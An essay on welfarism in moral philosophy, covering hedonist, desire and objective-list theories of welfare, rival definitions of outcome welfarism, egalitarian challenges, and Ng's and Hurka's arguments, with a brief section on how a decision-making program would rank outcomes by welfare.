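# Welfarism in moral theory and its use in valuing the outcomes of automated decisions

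## Welfare, outcomes and the ranking of outcomes

Welfarism is the view that individual welfare is the only thing that fundamentally matters. Welfare, or well-being, means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. A welfarist can care about forests, constitutions and scientific discoveries, but only for what they contribute to the lives of people or animals. Some philosophers apply this view to all of morality. Andrew Moore and Roger Crisp, for example, argued in 1996 for an "exclusiveness thesis", on which individual well-being is the only value with basic moral significance. Others apply it only to what makes one situation better than another. In *Equality of What?* (1979), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen described this narrower version as the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends entirely on the goodness of the utilities in it, where utilities are numbers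 that represent how well off each person is.

### What is good for someone

Philosophers mark welfare off from other kinds of value with the word "for". Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, takes a Vermeer as an example. The painting's serenity is a kind of goodness, but it isn't good for the painting. Looking at it may be good for us, which is a separate matter. Moral goodness comes apart from welfare in a similar way. If I give money to a development charity, my gift may be morally good, and its effects may be good for the people it reaches. Whether giving it was good for me is a further question. (G. E. Moore, in *Principia Ethica*, doubted that "good for me" means anything that plain "good" does not.)

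Money is good for people only because of what it gets them. Someone with a fortune in an account that nobody can ever open is no better off. Philosophers call such things instrumentally good for a person, and call something intrinsically good for a person if it benefits that person in itself. Heathwood (2010), in *Welfare*, illustrates the distinction with the advice psychologists and economists give people to marry, exercise and stay in touch with friends. The advice may be sound, but it concerns the causes of a good life, while a philosophical theory of welfare describes what those causes are supposed to produce.

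Welfare can be negative, as in a life of unrelieved agony that is worse for the person living it than no life at all. It can also rise or fall over a lifetime. In *The Examined Life* (1989), Robert Nozick compared two lives with the same total happiness, one steadily improving and one steadily declining. He thought most people would choose the improving life, and would even give up some happiness to get it. If they are right, a person's lifetime welfare depends on more than the sum of how well things went at each moment.

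### Three theories of welfare

Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of welfare into three kinds, and most philosophers in the field still use his classification.

Hedonism is the theory that welfare consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of classical utilitarianism, measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. John Stuart Mill added quality, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare could outrank any amount of a simpler one, though critics have since questioned whether that is still hedonism. The theory is attractive because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who never enjoys it, and because knowledge, friendship and freedom usually do make people happier.

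The standard test case is Nozick's experience machine. You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and the machine gives you whatever experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose them from a large library, two years at a time, and while inside you believe they are really happening. If only experiences count, you have no reason of self-interest to stay out. Nozick thought we would stay out anyway, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we are doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that nobody has manufactured.

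Hedonists can point out that some people don't share the intuition. Others may be reacting to how upset they would be if they found out, which a hedonist can count as a harm. Heathwood reports the critics' reply that hedonists cannot explain why the discovery should upset anyone. Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prefers a more radical defence. People get little pleasure from pursuing it directly and much more from absorbing themselves in activities they think worthwhile for their own sake, so the belief that real achievement matters in itself could be useful but false. This shows how we might come to have the intuition even if hedonism were true, but it gives no independent reason to think the intuition mistaken. The case therefore still has some force against hedonism, though much less than a refutation would.

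Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are fulfilled. A desire is fulfilled when the desired thing happens, whether or not the person feels satisfied. These theories avoid the experience machine objection, because someone who wants to write a great novel doesn't fulfil that desire by having the experience of writing one. The approach owes much of its popularity to economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and harder to compare between people, but could at least observe what people chose. Some desires need to be excluded, however. Parfit imagines meeting a sick stranger and strongly wanting him to recover. If the stranger later recovers and Parfit never hears of it, it is odd to think that Parfit's own life has gone better. Parfit therefore considers a version that counts only desires about one's own life.

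Restricting the theory in this way does not deal with Parfit's best-known case, in which he offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You would then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if it goes unmet for an hour. You would have ample supplies for life, and the injections would bring no pleasure and have no other effects. Parfit finds it implausible that the drug would make your life better. But a theory that simply sums fulfilled desires, weighted by strength, implies that it would, because you would fulfil a very strong desire every day, and the only desire counting against this is your milder, standing wish not to be an addict.

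Repairing the theory by ignoring any desire that you would rather not have would stop it from counting severe pain as bad, because a person in severe pain wants the pain to stop and would also rather not have that desire. Parfit instead suggests counting only "global" desires, which concern a whole life or some part of it taken as a whole. The theory would then count your preference about being an addict but not your craving on a particular day.

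In *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, Heathwood thinks the simple summing theory survives. Parfit himself holds that an experience is pleasant when the person having it wants to be having it. If so, an injection that you crave, notice and go on wanting while it happens must be pleasant, and the case starts to look like a taste for morning coffee. Calling it addiction suggests harm that the description has ruled out. You still wish not to be addicted, but Heathwood compares that wish to the guilt that someone with a severe religious upbringing feels about innocent pleasures. It would be best to lose the guilt, and second best to enjoy the pleasures anyway. This reply is good if wanting an experience is what makes it pleasant. Anyone who doubts that still has to explain why creating a desire and then satisfying it should count as a benefit.

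The remaining kind of theory is the objective list, on which certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list of goods includes knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. The bads include being deceived, manipulated or deprived of liberty. A desire theorist thinks deception is bad for me because I don't want to be deceived, while a list theorist thinks I don't want it because it is bad for me.

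List theories of welfare have trouble with people who don't want what is on the list. Heathwood's example is a man who finds the highest forms of intellectual activity completely hollow and is happy doing carpentry for a living and playing softball after work. Suppose he goes through the motions of studying organic chemistry for its own sake. It is hard to believe that his life is better for it, and the people who love him would not urge him to do it or think of a chemistry course as a reward for him. List theorists can accept that their view is élitist and insist that it is true. It doesn't follow that anyone may force the carpenter to study chemistry, since a theory about what is good for him leaves open whether other people may interfere.

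Many prefer a hybrid theory, on which a listed good benefits a person only if he enjoys or wants it. This handles the chemistry case, though perhaps not every case. Heathwood imagines treating a friend to a concert, where the friend would be ecstatic to hear Madonna and mildly pleased to hear Miles Davis. If Davis's music is sufficiently more worthy of enjoyment, the hybrid theorist must conclude that the friend would benefit more from hearing Davis, which seems wrong.

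Philosophers have reached no consensus on which theory of welfare is correct, but in ordinary cases the choice often makes little difference. A child who recovers from a painful disease is better off on all three theories, because she has less pain, gets something she badly wanted and can go back to her friends and schooling. As Heathwood points out, we can know that malnutrition is bad for people without knowing the correct theory of welfare.

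### Why a welfarist can hold any of the three

A theory of welfare is an account of what makes a life good for the one living it. Welfarism is the further claim that nothing besides welfare fundamentally counts, and it is compatible with any theory of welfare. For example, a hedonist finds the value of a friendship in the pleasure it gives the friends, a desire theorist in the fact that they want it, and a list theorist in the friendship itself. If all three are also welfarists, they agree that the friendship has no value beyond what it is worth to the friends and anyone else it affects.

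Someone can also be a hedonist about welfare and reject welfarism. They could think that pleasure is the only thing that is good for people, and still think that a canyon nobody sees has value of its own.

A welfarist's verdicts depend on which theory of welfare they hold. Suppose everyone in a town enters an experience machine and enjoys it enormously. A hedonist must count this as an improvement if the pleasures are large enough. For a desire theorist, it matters how many of the inhabitants wanted something the machine can't give them, such as raising actual children. A welfarist with a long enough objective list can include much that first looks like a rival to welfare, such as knowledge or liberty, provided it is counted as good for the person who has it.

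### Outcomes and what makes them better

An outcome here means everything that would be the case if a given option were chosen, including the act itself and its near and distant effects. If a council can build either a bridge or a clinic, it has two outcomes to compare, each a complete way things could go.

When people call one outcome better than another without adding "for" anybody, they mean that it is better simpliciter, meaning that it makes the world better, whoever benefits. This is easy to confuse with welfare, because what is good for someone is usually also good in general. Heathwood gives two examples in which they may differ. Perhaps some people deserve to be badly off, so that what makes life worse for them makes the world better. And perhaps the existence of something beautiful is good even if no one will ever enjoy it. Outcome welfarism, the narrower version of the view, holds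 that the goodness of an outcome depends only on how good or bad things are for the individuals in it.

### The parts of utilitarianism

A ranking of outcomes does not by itself settle what anyone ought to do. That also takes a theory of right action, and the simplest to combine with a ranking is consequentialism, the view that the rightness of acts depends only on the value of outcomes. Utilitarianism, in its familiar form, is the view that we ought to bring about the greatest total welfare. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, divide it into consequentialism, welfarism and what they call sum-ranking, which means ranking outcomes by adding up everyone's welfare. One can accept any two of these and reject the third.

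Sum-ranking is perhaps the easiest to remove. Suppose three people would have welfare levels of 9, 9 and 9 in one outcome and 20, 8 and 2 in another. Such a list, with one number for each person, is a welfare profile. The totals are 27 and 30, so a utilitarian prefers the second outcome. Someone who ranks outcomes by the position of the worst-off person prefers the first, since 9 is more than 2. Both are welfarists because they use only the numbers in the profiles, and both assume that a 9 means the same level of welfare for everyone. Economists often attribute the worst-off rule to John Rawls, the American political philosopher. But as Sen points out, Rawls measured people's positions by what he called social primary goods, not by their utility, so his own principle is not welfarist.

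Someone can rank outcomes by total welfare without being a consequentialist. A surgeon could save five patients by killing a sixth for his organs. She might judge the outcome with five survivors better because its total welfare is higher, and still hold that killing him is wrong. She is a welfarist about outcomes who thinks that the value of outcomes doesn't settle which acts are right. Sen and Williams draw the same distinction when they treat welfarism as a way of answering "how is society going?" and utilitarianism as also a criterion of public action.

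A consequentialist who rejects only welfarism still adds up values, but includes some that are not part of anyone's life. On this view, it could be right to save a remote coral reef even if doing so somewhat reduced human welfare and the reef's survival never made any person or animal better off.

The distinctions matter because an objection to one part often does not apply to the others. If killing the sixth patient seems monstrous, consequentialism may be at fault. If preferring 20, 8 and 2 seems unfair, that may be a reason to stop adding up welfare but still judge outcomes by welfare alone.

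### Why a program needs such a criterion

A human official can compare two outcomes by a general impression without recording what went into it. A computer program that chooses by comparing outcomes must assign each one a number, and somebody has to decide which facts may affect that number. Under welfarism, only facts about people's utility may. Sen and Williams suggest viewing a moral principle as a requirement to exclude certain kinds of information from moral judgement, and they describe how much utilitarianism excludes. Welfarism reduces everything known about the *n* people in an outcome to *n* pieces of information about their utility. Sum-ranking then adds these into a single total, which doesn't show how much utility each person has. Consequentialism extends the restriction to actions, so that only the total utility of an act's outcome is relevant to whether the act is right.

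Suppose a program must give a hospital's only free bed to one of two patients. Its records contain their diagnoses, a promise that a nurse made to one of them, and the fact that the other once gave the hospital a large donation. If the program's designers are outcome welfarists, the diagnoses may affect the value it assigns to each outcome, because they bear on how each patient's life will go with or without the bed. The designers will have to use a measurable proxy for welfare, since hospital records don't contain welfare itself. The promise may affect these values only to the extent that breaking it would leave someone worse off, for instance by making patients too distrustful to seek treatment. The donation doesn't affect them unless turning the donor away would leave later patients without care.

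## What Moore and Crisp mean by welfarism

In *Welfarism in moral theory*, Moore and Crisp (1996) defend welfarism as the claim that the well-being of individuals matters morally and that nothing else fundamentally does. Their view is wider than outcome welfarism because it also rules out the view that the hospital ought to keep the nurse's promise simply because the nurse made it. An outcome welfarist can accept that view and still leave the promise out of the value of the two outcomes.

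Almost everyone accepts that well-being matters, and Crisp remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that nobody would give any credence to a moral theory on which it didn't. The controversial part of welfarism is the exclusiveness thesis, the claim that no other value has "basic moral significance", a phrase Holtug quotes in *Welfarism* (2003).

Moore and Crisp defend this view against four critics: G. E. Moore, the American legal philosopher Donald Regan, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, and Sen, who thinks that facts about welfare are not enough to judge how well things are going. They argue that all four criticisms fail, and end with a critical survey of the problems that welfarism still faces.

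### What it is to matter fundamentally

The exclusiveness thesis would be absurd without the word "basic" (or "fundamentally" in the other formulation), because liberty and honesty obviously matter. Suppose a government closes every independent newspaper. A welfarist can condemn this as strongly as anyone, but only on the grounds that it makes people's lives worse. Readers won't find out that their water is contaminated, officials will steal money meant for schools, and people who want to speak will be afraid to. A welfarist with liberty on their objective list can add that losing it is itself bad for the people who lose it. But no welfarist can say that the closures would still be wrong if they made nobody's life worse in any way, now or later.

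The economist Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, suggests testing whether a value is fundamental by repeatedly asking why it matters. If free speech matters because people enjoy it, the answer is about welfare. If it matters because it deters dictatorship, we can ask why deterring dictatorship is desirable. Ng thinks most people, if pressed, will eventually give an answer about welfare. He also points out that we extend a right against being kicked to animals but not to chairs, and the obvious reason is that animals feel pain. He thinks welfare can also settle conflicts between principles. When a Melbourne radio station sacked a broadcaster for racist comments, its spokesman acknowledged the principle of free speech but said it had limits. Ng would set those limits according to how much the speech ultimately damages welfare.

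Ng allows that it may be best in practice to treat some rights as sacred, so a welfarist need not weigh up welfare every time someone wants to speak. People also come to value rights for their own sake, so violating one upsets them, and a welfarist has to count that too. A welfarist and a believer in basic rights may therefore behave in much the same way and disagree only about why.

I doubt that Ng's questions can settle that disagreement. Someone who thinks that people are entitled to speak their minds can treat that entitlement as basic, much as Ng treats happiness. His examples show that many rights we care about are closely connected with welfare, but a believer in basic rights can usually agree with that.

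Knowledge is a harder test for welfarism, because many people think it worth having even when it doesn't benefit us. Ng imagines two peoples on planets light years apart, one prosperous and happy, the other poor and happy. They can't help each other or learn anything useful from each other. If they learned of each other's existence, the prosperous people would be miserable because they couldn't help, and the poor people would be miserable at the comparison. Ng concludes that this knowledge would be bad. A pluralist, who thinks that knowledge and welfare both have basic value, can agree, since the misery may outweigh the value of knowing. Ng adds that he would think the knowledge undesirable even if it left both peoples only slightly worse off overall, and would be indifferent to it if its net effect on welfare were zero. A welfarist ought to say this, but a pluralist who would still rather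 the two peoples knew has no reason yet to change their mind.

### Morality as a whole

Moore and Crisp's claim is about everything that matters morally, including duties and rights as well as the goodness of outcomes. The surgeon who refuses to kill a sixth patient to save five can be an outcome welfarist, but whether she can also accept the exclusiveness thesis depends on why she refuses. She can't accept it if she thinks the prohibition on killing has a force unconnected with what is good for anyone. But if she thinks killing the patient is wrong because it would take away a life that is good for him, her reason rests on well-being, even though she won't trade his well-being against the others'.

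In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Crisp describes welfarism as the claim that the justificatory force of any moral reason ultimately rests on well-being. He bases this on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's principle that anything good or bad is so because of what it contributes to human life, which Crisp extends to non-human animals. Utilitarians may say that any departure from maximizing well-being must rest on something other than well-being, such as rights or equality. But defenders of rights can reply that rights are rights to goods such as freedom, or to the absence of bads such as the suffering of torture. Crisp doesn't take a side, and says that "the interpretation of welfarism is itself a matter of dispute".

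The exclusiveness thesis is weaker than outcome welfarism in one respect. Read literally, it excludes only other values with basic *moral* significance. It is therefore compatible with the view that a canyon nobody sees has aesthetic value and makes the world better, but that this gives nobody any moral reason to do anything. An outcome welfarist has to deny that the canyon makes the world better.

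Ng starts with a claim about as wide as Moore and Crisp's, that ultimately only effects on people's utilities can make an act or a rule right or wrong. He then narrows it because of cases like this one. One man sacrifices a great deal trying to save a dying stranger but, through ignorance, hastens the death. Another tries to kill someone for fun and accidentally does some good. Most people think better of the first man, and not only because he is likely to do more good in future. Ng therefore judges motives and consequences separately and applies welfarism only to consequences. This makes welfarism easier to defend, but Ng gives up the claim that welfare explains everything in morality.

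Keller's *Welfarism* (2009) also treats welfarism as a view about morality, but opens with a looser description, that morality is centrally concerned with the welfare of individuals. Someone who gave honesty some small weight of its own could probably accept this description while rejecting the exclusiveness thesis. Keller complains that welfarism is "neither consistently defined nor well understood", and the definitions of outcome welfarism support this complaint.

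### Rival definitions

Sen alone gave three, as Holtug points out. In *Utilitarianism and Welfarism* (1979), Sen required the relative goodness of states of affairs to depend exclusively on individual utilities and to be an increasing function of them. If *W* is the value of an outcome and *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the utilities of the *n* people in it, this means that

*W* = *f*(*u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ),

where *W* goes up whenever somebody's utility goes up and nobody's goes down. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), Sen dropped the second requirement and asked only that goodness be a function of information about utility. On the following page of the same book, he described welfarism as the view that individual utilities are the only things of intrinsic value.

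The claim that goodness is a function of people's utilities is not equivalent to the claim that it is an increasing function of them. A misanthrope who thinks an outcome is better the more miserable everyone is would count as a welfarist under the first claim, because he needs only people's utilities to judge outcomes. Nobody wants to call him a welfarist, and requiring the function to be increasing excludes him.

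Other philosophers define welfarism by what it excludes. Shelly Kagan calls a view welfarist if it claims that well-being is all that matters. Wayne Sumner says that welfarism is monistic, meaning that it recognizes a single basic value, and that this value must be agent-neutral, so an egoist who thinks that only his own welfare matters is not a welfarist. Holtug argues that philosophers often conflate these definitions and that none of them captures all our basic intuitions about what welfarism is. He suggests that different definitions may suit different contexts.

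In *Welfarism*, Bramble defines welfarism broadly as the view that facts about well-being fully determine the relative value of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete history of the universe. He distinguishes pure welfarists, who count only how well or badly off individuals are, from impure welfarists, who may also count other facts about well-being, such as what kind of pleasure someone is feeling, whether they deserve to be well off, or how well-being is distributed across the population.

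Bramble's other division concerns worlds with different inhabitants. Suppose one world contains only Ann and Bob, each with a welfare level of 5, and another contains only Carla and Dev, each with a level of 9. A wide welfarist can say that the second world is better because the people in it are better off, whoever they are. A narrow welfarist thinks that one world can be better than another only if at least one individual exists in both, so these two worlds are incomparable. For Bramble, the paradigm of welfarism is both pure and narrow. On this view, whenever one world is better than another in some respect, it is because somebody who exists in both is better off in some respect.

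### Is an egalitarian a welfarist?

The difference between the definitions is clear in the case of a strict egalitarian, someone who cares only about how welfare is distributed. In a two-person case, she prefers the welfare profile (4, 4) to (8, 4) because it is more equal, and she is indifferent between (4, 4) and (8, 8).

The egalitarian judges outcomes using only the utility numbers in the profiles, so she meets Sen's weaker 1987 condition. She does not meet his 1979 condition, because raising the first person from 4 to 8 harms nobody but, in her view, makes the outcome worse. She also is not a welfarist if welfarism requires that only utilities have intrinsic value, since she values a relation between them. Kagan himself concludes that welfarists cannot be egalitarians.

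Bramble classes the strict egalitarian as an impure welfarist, because Bramble takes pure welfarism to imply that things can be better only if some being is in some way better off. Nobody is better off in (4, 4) than in (8, 4), although welfare is more equal. Without that assumption the classification is slightly puzzling, since pure welfarists count levels of welfare, and everyone's levels determine how equal they are. The strict egalitarian also seems to be a wide welfarist, since she can compare how equal two populations are even if they have no member in common.

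Few egalitarians are this strict. A more moderate one might value welfare and equality together, for instance by adding up the two people's welfare and subtracting half the gap between them:

*W* = *u*₁ + *u*₂ − ½|*u*₁ − *u*₂|.

This gives (8, 4) a value of 12 − 2 = 10 and (4, 4) a value of 8, so she prefers the unequal outcome. She will always prefer an outcome that is better for someone and worse for no one. If the better-off person gains one unit, the total rises by one and the penalty for inequality by only a half. So she passes Sen's 1979 test. But she still thinks (4, 4) is better in one respect, because it is more equal, so individual welfare isn't the only thing she values for its own sake, and Kagan's definition excludes her too.

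Holtug discusses a view of this kind, which holds that equality matters, but never enough to make an outcome better when it is worse for some people and better for no one. He notes that not all egalitarians welcome this restriction. Dennis McKerlie, for example, sees no particular reason why the two values should always balance out in this way.

The exclusiveness thesis appears to rule out both egalitarians, since they treat equality as a second value with basic moral significance. They can avoid this if inequality is bad *for* the people at the bottom, apart from any envy or poverty it brings. Philosophers disagree about whether it is. According to Holtug, John Broome favours a version of egalitarianism on which inequality affects individuals, while T. M. Scanlon and Larry Temkin think that it can make the world worse without making anyone worse off. If Broome is right, an egalitarian can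 accept the exclusiveness thesis, but the welfare numbers must then already include the harm of being worse off than others. The strict egalitarian would have to give up her preference for (4, 4) over (8, 4), because nobody is better off in (4, 4).

Crisp suggests in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people who defend equality may really be concerned to give priority to those who are worse off. Someone with that concern thinks it is more urgent to help the person at 4 than the person at 8, but doesn't object to the gap between them as such. This does look like a concern for well-being. I think she has a much better claim to be called a welfarist than either of the others, though Bramble would presumably still call her impure.

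### Ng's argument from a world without feeling

Even if Moore and Crisp have answered their four critics, someone might still want a reason to believe the exclusiveness thesis. Bramble describes two main attractions of welfarism. The first is that many people feel nothing would matter if there were no sentient beings. The second is that the things that seem most obviously good, such as health and prosperity, seem good chiefly because they make lives better, while pain and injury seem bad chiefly because they make lives worse. These examples make it natural to guess that all value works this way, but they leave room for the exceptions that are the subject of the dispute.

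Ng turns the first of these attractions into an argument with three axioms:

1. **A1:** If a world contains no conscious beings, nothing in it has any moral consequence.
2. **A2:** The same is true if a world contains no sentient beings, meaning beings that can be happy or miserable.
3. **A3:** If a world does contain sentient beings, whatever has moral consequence has it ultimately because of effects on their feelings of happiness or unhappiness.

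Ng uses "world" to mean all of space and time. No creatures will ever evolve in a lifeless world, so there is no point in preserving its scenery for any that might come later. Many people will find A1 plausible on this understanding, though G. E. Moore thought a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody could ever see either.

The step from A1 to A2 concerns beings who can perceive things but feel no pleasure or pain. To test whether lying would be wrong among them, Ng imagines that everyone in our world loses the capacity to feel and all memory of life before. Arthur, who lives in our world as it is now, says that lying would still be wrong there. Ng then imagines another world, very like ours except that lies do no damage and people tell them to add colour to life, as we tell jokes. Arthur's counterpart in that world thinks that lying is good and says it would still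 be good if everyone there lost their feelings and memories. But Ng stipulates that the two worlds, once changed, are exactly alike, and the same act in the same world can't be both bad and good. Ng thinks we should avoid this absurdity by accepting A2.

We could also avoid it by supposing that one of the two men is mistaken. Someone who thinks lying is wrong in itself will say that growing up among harmless lies has misled Arthur's counterpart. The case does suggest that our attitudes to lying owe a lot to its usual effects, which is some evidence for Ng's view, but not nearly enough to establish A2. There are also reasons to doubt A2 that don't involve lying. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, argues that autonomous beings, who can govern themselves and whose thoughts and actions are their own, could merit respect even if they had no welfare.

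The weakest step is the one from A2 to A3. Ng supposes that A3 is false. Then something could matter morally in our world without affecting anyone's feelings, directly or indirectly. If so, he says, it should also be able to matter in a world of beings who have no feelings, since there is "no morally relevant difference between the two". According to A2, nothing matters in such a world, so Ng concludes that A3 is true.

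However, there may well be a morally relevant difference between the two worlds, since one has sentient beings in it and the other doesn't. For example, equality of welfare can't matter in a world where nobody has any welfare, so an egalitarian can accept A2 and still think that in our world it matters in itself how equally people share welfare. Similarly, someone might think that beauty has value of its own, but only when there is somebody to appreciate it. Ng moves from the claim that nothing matters without sentient beings to the claim that nothing matters except how they feel, but the second claim could be false even if the first is true.

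Even a welfarist may want to reject A3, because it assumes hedonism. A list theorist who thinks that deception harms its victim, even if it never affects how anyone feels, is as much a welfarist as Ng is. She can accept the exclusiveness thesis but has to reject A3.

### Making people worse off for no one's benefit

Keller offers a different reason to be a welfarist. Bramble quotes him as saying that a non-welfarist should pause when her view recommends making some individuals worse off to uphold a value that, in that case, is "of no good to anyone". Bramble thinks such views can look fetishistic. He asks how you would feel if someone used a scarce resource in a way that benefited nobody, when it could easily have helped you or someone you love.

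Even a moderate non-welfarist may have to recommend an outcome that is worse for everyone. *Near Utilitarian Alternatives*, part of an online textbook on utilitarianism, describes a moderate environmentalist who would always save people before trees in a wildfire, but who thinks that large gains in environmental value can make up for small losses of well-being. Suppose that two outcomes both have the welfare profile (9, 9, 9), and that one of them also contains a remote forest that never affects anyone's life. She thinks that the outcome with the forest is better. If so, there should be some loss, perhaps a very small one, that would be worth imposing on all three people to keep the forest, even though everyone would then be worse off.

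She could avoid this by counting the forest's value only when two outcomes are equal in welfare. But then the forest would matter less than the mildest headache, and environmentalists think it matters more than that. The same reasoning applies to other values that can vary while everyone's welfare stays the same, such as keeping promises to the dead.

Most people who hold these views will accept the consequence, because they think some things are worth a sacrifice even if nobody benefits. Keller argues that this should make them uneasy, but that doesn't show they are wrong. I still find Keller's point more persuasive than Ng's argument, because it doesn't depend on what we should say about worlds with no feelings in them, and it gives the person who loses out a fair complaint.

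Bramble thinks that impure welfarists face the charge as well, because on their view what is best may not be best for anyone. Taken literally, that is also true of pure welfarism. If two people's welfare levels could be (10, 0), (0, 10) or (6, 6), a utilitarian chooses (6, 6), which is not the best option for either person. The complaint must be about counting a change as an improvement when nobody gains from it. Strict egalitarians are certainly open to that complaint. Bramble's example has only two people, Freddy, who can see, and John, who is blind, and it doesn't seem good in any way to blind Freddy.

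The moderate egalitarian would never recommend blinding Freddy, but she must say that it would be better in one respect. Philosophers disagree about how serious a problem this is. Temkin has tried to answer the objection, and Holtug has argued that he fails. But in Keller's cases a view recommends making people worse off for no one's benefit, which the moderate egalitarian's view never does. Keller's charge therefore gives us a reason to accept welfarism as Sen defined it in 1979, on which value depends only on people's utilities and rises with them. It gives much less support to the exclusiveness thesis, because the moderate egalitarian can satisfy Sen's definition and still think that equality matters for its own sake.

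## Whether welfare is a distinct value that belongs to individuals

When Keller complains about values that are of no good to anyone, he assumes that being good *for* someone is a distinct kind of value. G. E. Moore and Regan denied that it is. In *The Status of Well-Being*, Scanlon (1996) agrees that lives go better or worse for the people who live them, but thinks we have little use for the idea of well-being when we decide what to do. Taylor instead objects to the claim that whatever is good must be good for individuals.

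### "My own good"

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Crisp introduces the difficulty by imagining a universe that contains only a stunning Vermeer. If the painting has value even though nobody sees it, the value of that universe is just the value of the painting. A second universe contains only one person, living a life that is good for her. This universe is surely better than an empty one. But if the only value in it is value for her, it is hard to see what makes the universe good, and not only good for her. If we call the universe good because of what it contains for her, we seem to have added a second value to the value for her.

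G. E. Moore's own target in *Principia Ethica* was egoism. Moore thought that when an egoist calls pleasure "my own good", this can mean only that the pleasure I get is good, or that my getting it is good. The words "my own" refer to where the good thing is, not to a special kind of goodness. And if it is good that I get the pleasure, other people have as much reason to promote it as I have.

Regan revived this argument and turned it against the idea of welfare in *Why Am I My Brother's Keeper?* (2004), eight years after Moore and Crisp had replied to his earlier criticism. His title points to the problem. If my welfare is a value only for me, why should it give you any reason to help me? In premises, the challenge is roughly this:

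1. When we call something in my life good for me, we mean either that it is good simpliciter and happens to be in my life, or that it has a separate kind of value, which is value for me.
2. Value for me would give reasons only to me.
3. My welfare gives reasons to other people too.
4. So my welfare matters because the good things in my life are good simpliciter, and "good for" names no further value that morality needs.

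Crisp replies that G. E. Moore's argument assumes what it sets out to prove, that we can make every evaluative judgement we want with the word "good" alone. The statement "it is good that I get pleasure" is impersonal, like the claim that the Vermeer universe is good, and it leaves out the special feature of welfare, which is that it is good for someone. Crisp also suggests that we could avoid calling the one-person universe good. We could say instead that it contains a life that is good for the person living it, and that this may give us a reason to bring such a universe about.

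Crisp is right that G. E. Moore gives no independent reason to think "my own good" has only two possible meanings. A welfarist can also deny the argument's second premise, since what is good for one person might give everyone a reason to act. But a critic can still challenge the notion of "good for" without assuming anything, by asking what we would lose if we stopped using the term.

### Hurka's redundancy argument

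Hurka (2020), in *Against ‘Good For’/‘Well-Being’, for ‘Simply Good’*, thinks we would lose nothing. He has no quarrel with most everyday uses of the phrase. "Regular oil changes are good for a car" is a plain factual claim, and someone who hears that pleasure is good for you will probably expect to learn about its effects on, say, blood pressure. Hurka's target is the philosophers' idea of a value that is neither a plain fact nor a variety of good simpliciter. He takes a welfarist who is also a hedonist and sets out her view like this:

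1. We ought to promote what is good simpliciter.
2. Only what is good for individuals is good simpliciter.
3. Only pleasure is good for individuals.
4. So only pleasure is good simpliciter.
5. So we ought to promote only pleasure.

Someone who believes that we ought to promote what is good simpliciter, and that only pleasure is good in this sense, would also conclude that we ought to promote pleasure. Hurka asks what the welfarist adds by appealing to what is "good for" someone.

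Someone who thinks welfare is a distinct value might say that a thing can be good for me only because of its relation to me, for example because it fulfils my desires or suits my nature. The happiness of beings on a distant planet I have never heard of may be good, but it isn't good for me. Hurka accepts this, but points out that the same relations could make things good simpliciter, not just good for someone. Knowledge, for instance, is a relation between a person's beliefs and the world, and many philosophers have thought it good without claiming that it is good for anyone.

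A defender of welfare as a distinct value might instead say that the value itself is relative to the individual, and not just the facts that give rise to it. Hurka complains that nobody has explained what this means. If "good for" applies to the same things as "good simpliciter", on the same grounds, and makes no difference to what we should care about or why, he sees no reason to believe in an extra value.

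Hurka seems to explain adequately why it matters who gets a benefit without using the concept of "good for". Suppose we can give a small pleasure to Ann or a slightly larger one to Bob. If we choose Bob, we may reasonably regret what Ann has missed, whereas nobody regrets taking $50 instead of $20. Hurka's explanation is that Ann's pleasure and Bob's are separate good things, and Ann's will now never exist, while the $50 can buy whatever the $20 could have bought.

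Connie Rosati defends "good for" in *Objectivism and Relational Good* (2008) by arguing that what is good for you gives reasons to you and to others because you are valuable. This answers Regan's question, since I have reason to care about what is good for my brother if my brother himself matters. But Hurka points out that someone who speaks only of good simpliciter can also say that people are good, and that this explains why their pleasure is good. Rosati allows that the value of persons may be of G. E. Moore's kind. So she gives a good reason to reject the premise that value for me can't give reasons to you, but she doesn't show that value for a person is a separate kind of value.

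Hurka also argues that "good for" is not enough on its own, though Crisp's suggestion about the one-person universe might make it seem so. If one act would be better for Ann and another better for Bob, we can't tell from those two facts alone which to choose. Richard Kraut, who rejects good simpliciter, thinks we should save a human rather than a plant because flourishing is better for the human than for the plant. But suppose each would develop 80 per cent of its capacities. Hurka doesn't see how Kraut can rank one above the other without thinking that human capacities are simply better. Kraut could say that we just have more reason to save the human. On one common analysis of value, though, an outcome is better precisely when everyone has more reason to want it. Outcome welfarists don't share Kraut's problem, because they already believe that some outcomes are better than others simpliciter.

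### What welfarists would lose

If Hurka is right, welfarists can keep much of their view. The English philosopher Hastings Rashdall, who used only the notion of good simpliciter, wrote that "there is no good that is not the good of some individual". He concluded that an equal distribution is not good in itself. A welfarist could follow him and say that only states of individuals are good, so a forest that affects nobody would still have no value.

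The phrase "states of individuals" is too broad, however. Thomas Nagel thought that an intellectual advance has value merely because some member of the species understands it. Some mathematician has to understand a new theorem, but on Nagel's view its value doesn't depend on improving her life. Hurka therefore describes a narrower class of "fully personal" goods, which improve the world only by improving someone's life. A welfarist who doesn't use the concept of "good for" can say that all goods are fully personal.

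But a life can be better without being better for the person who lives it. Scanlon gives the example of someone who sacrifices her own well-being for others. Her life may be especially valuable because of that sacrifice, but only if she really gave something up. If a better life is just a life with more good simpliciter in it, the restated welfarism may have to count her sacrifice as a gain in welfare.

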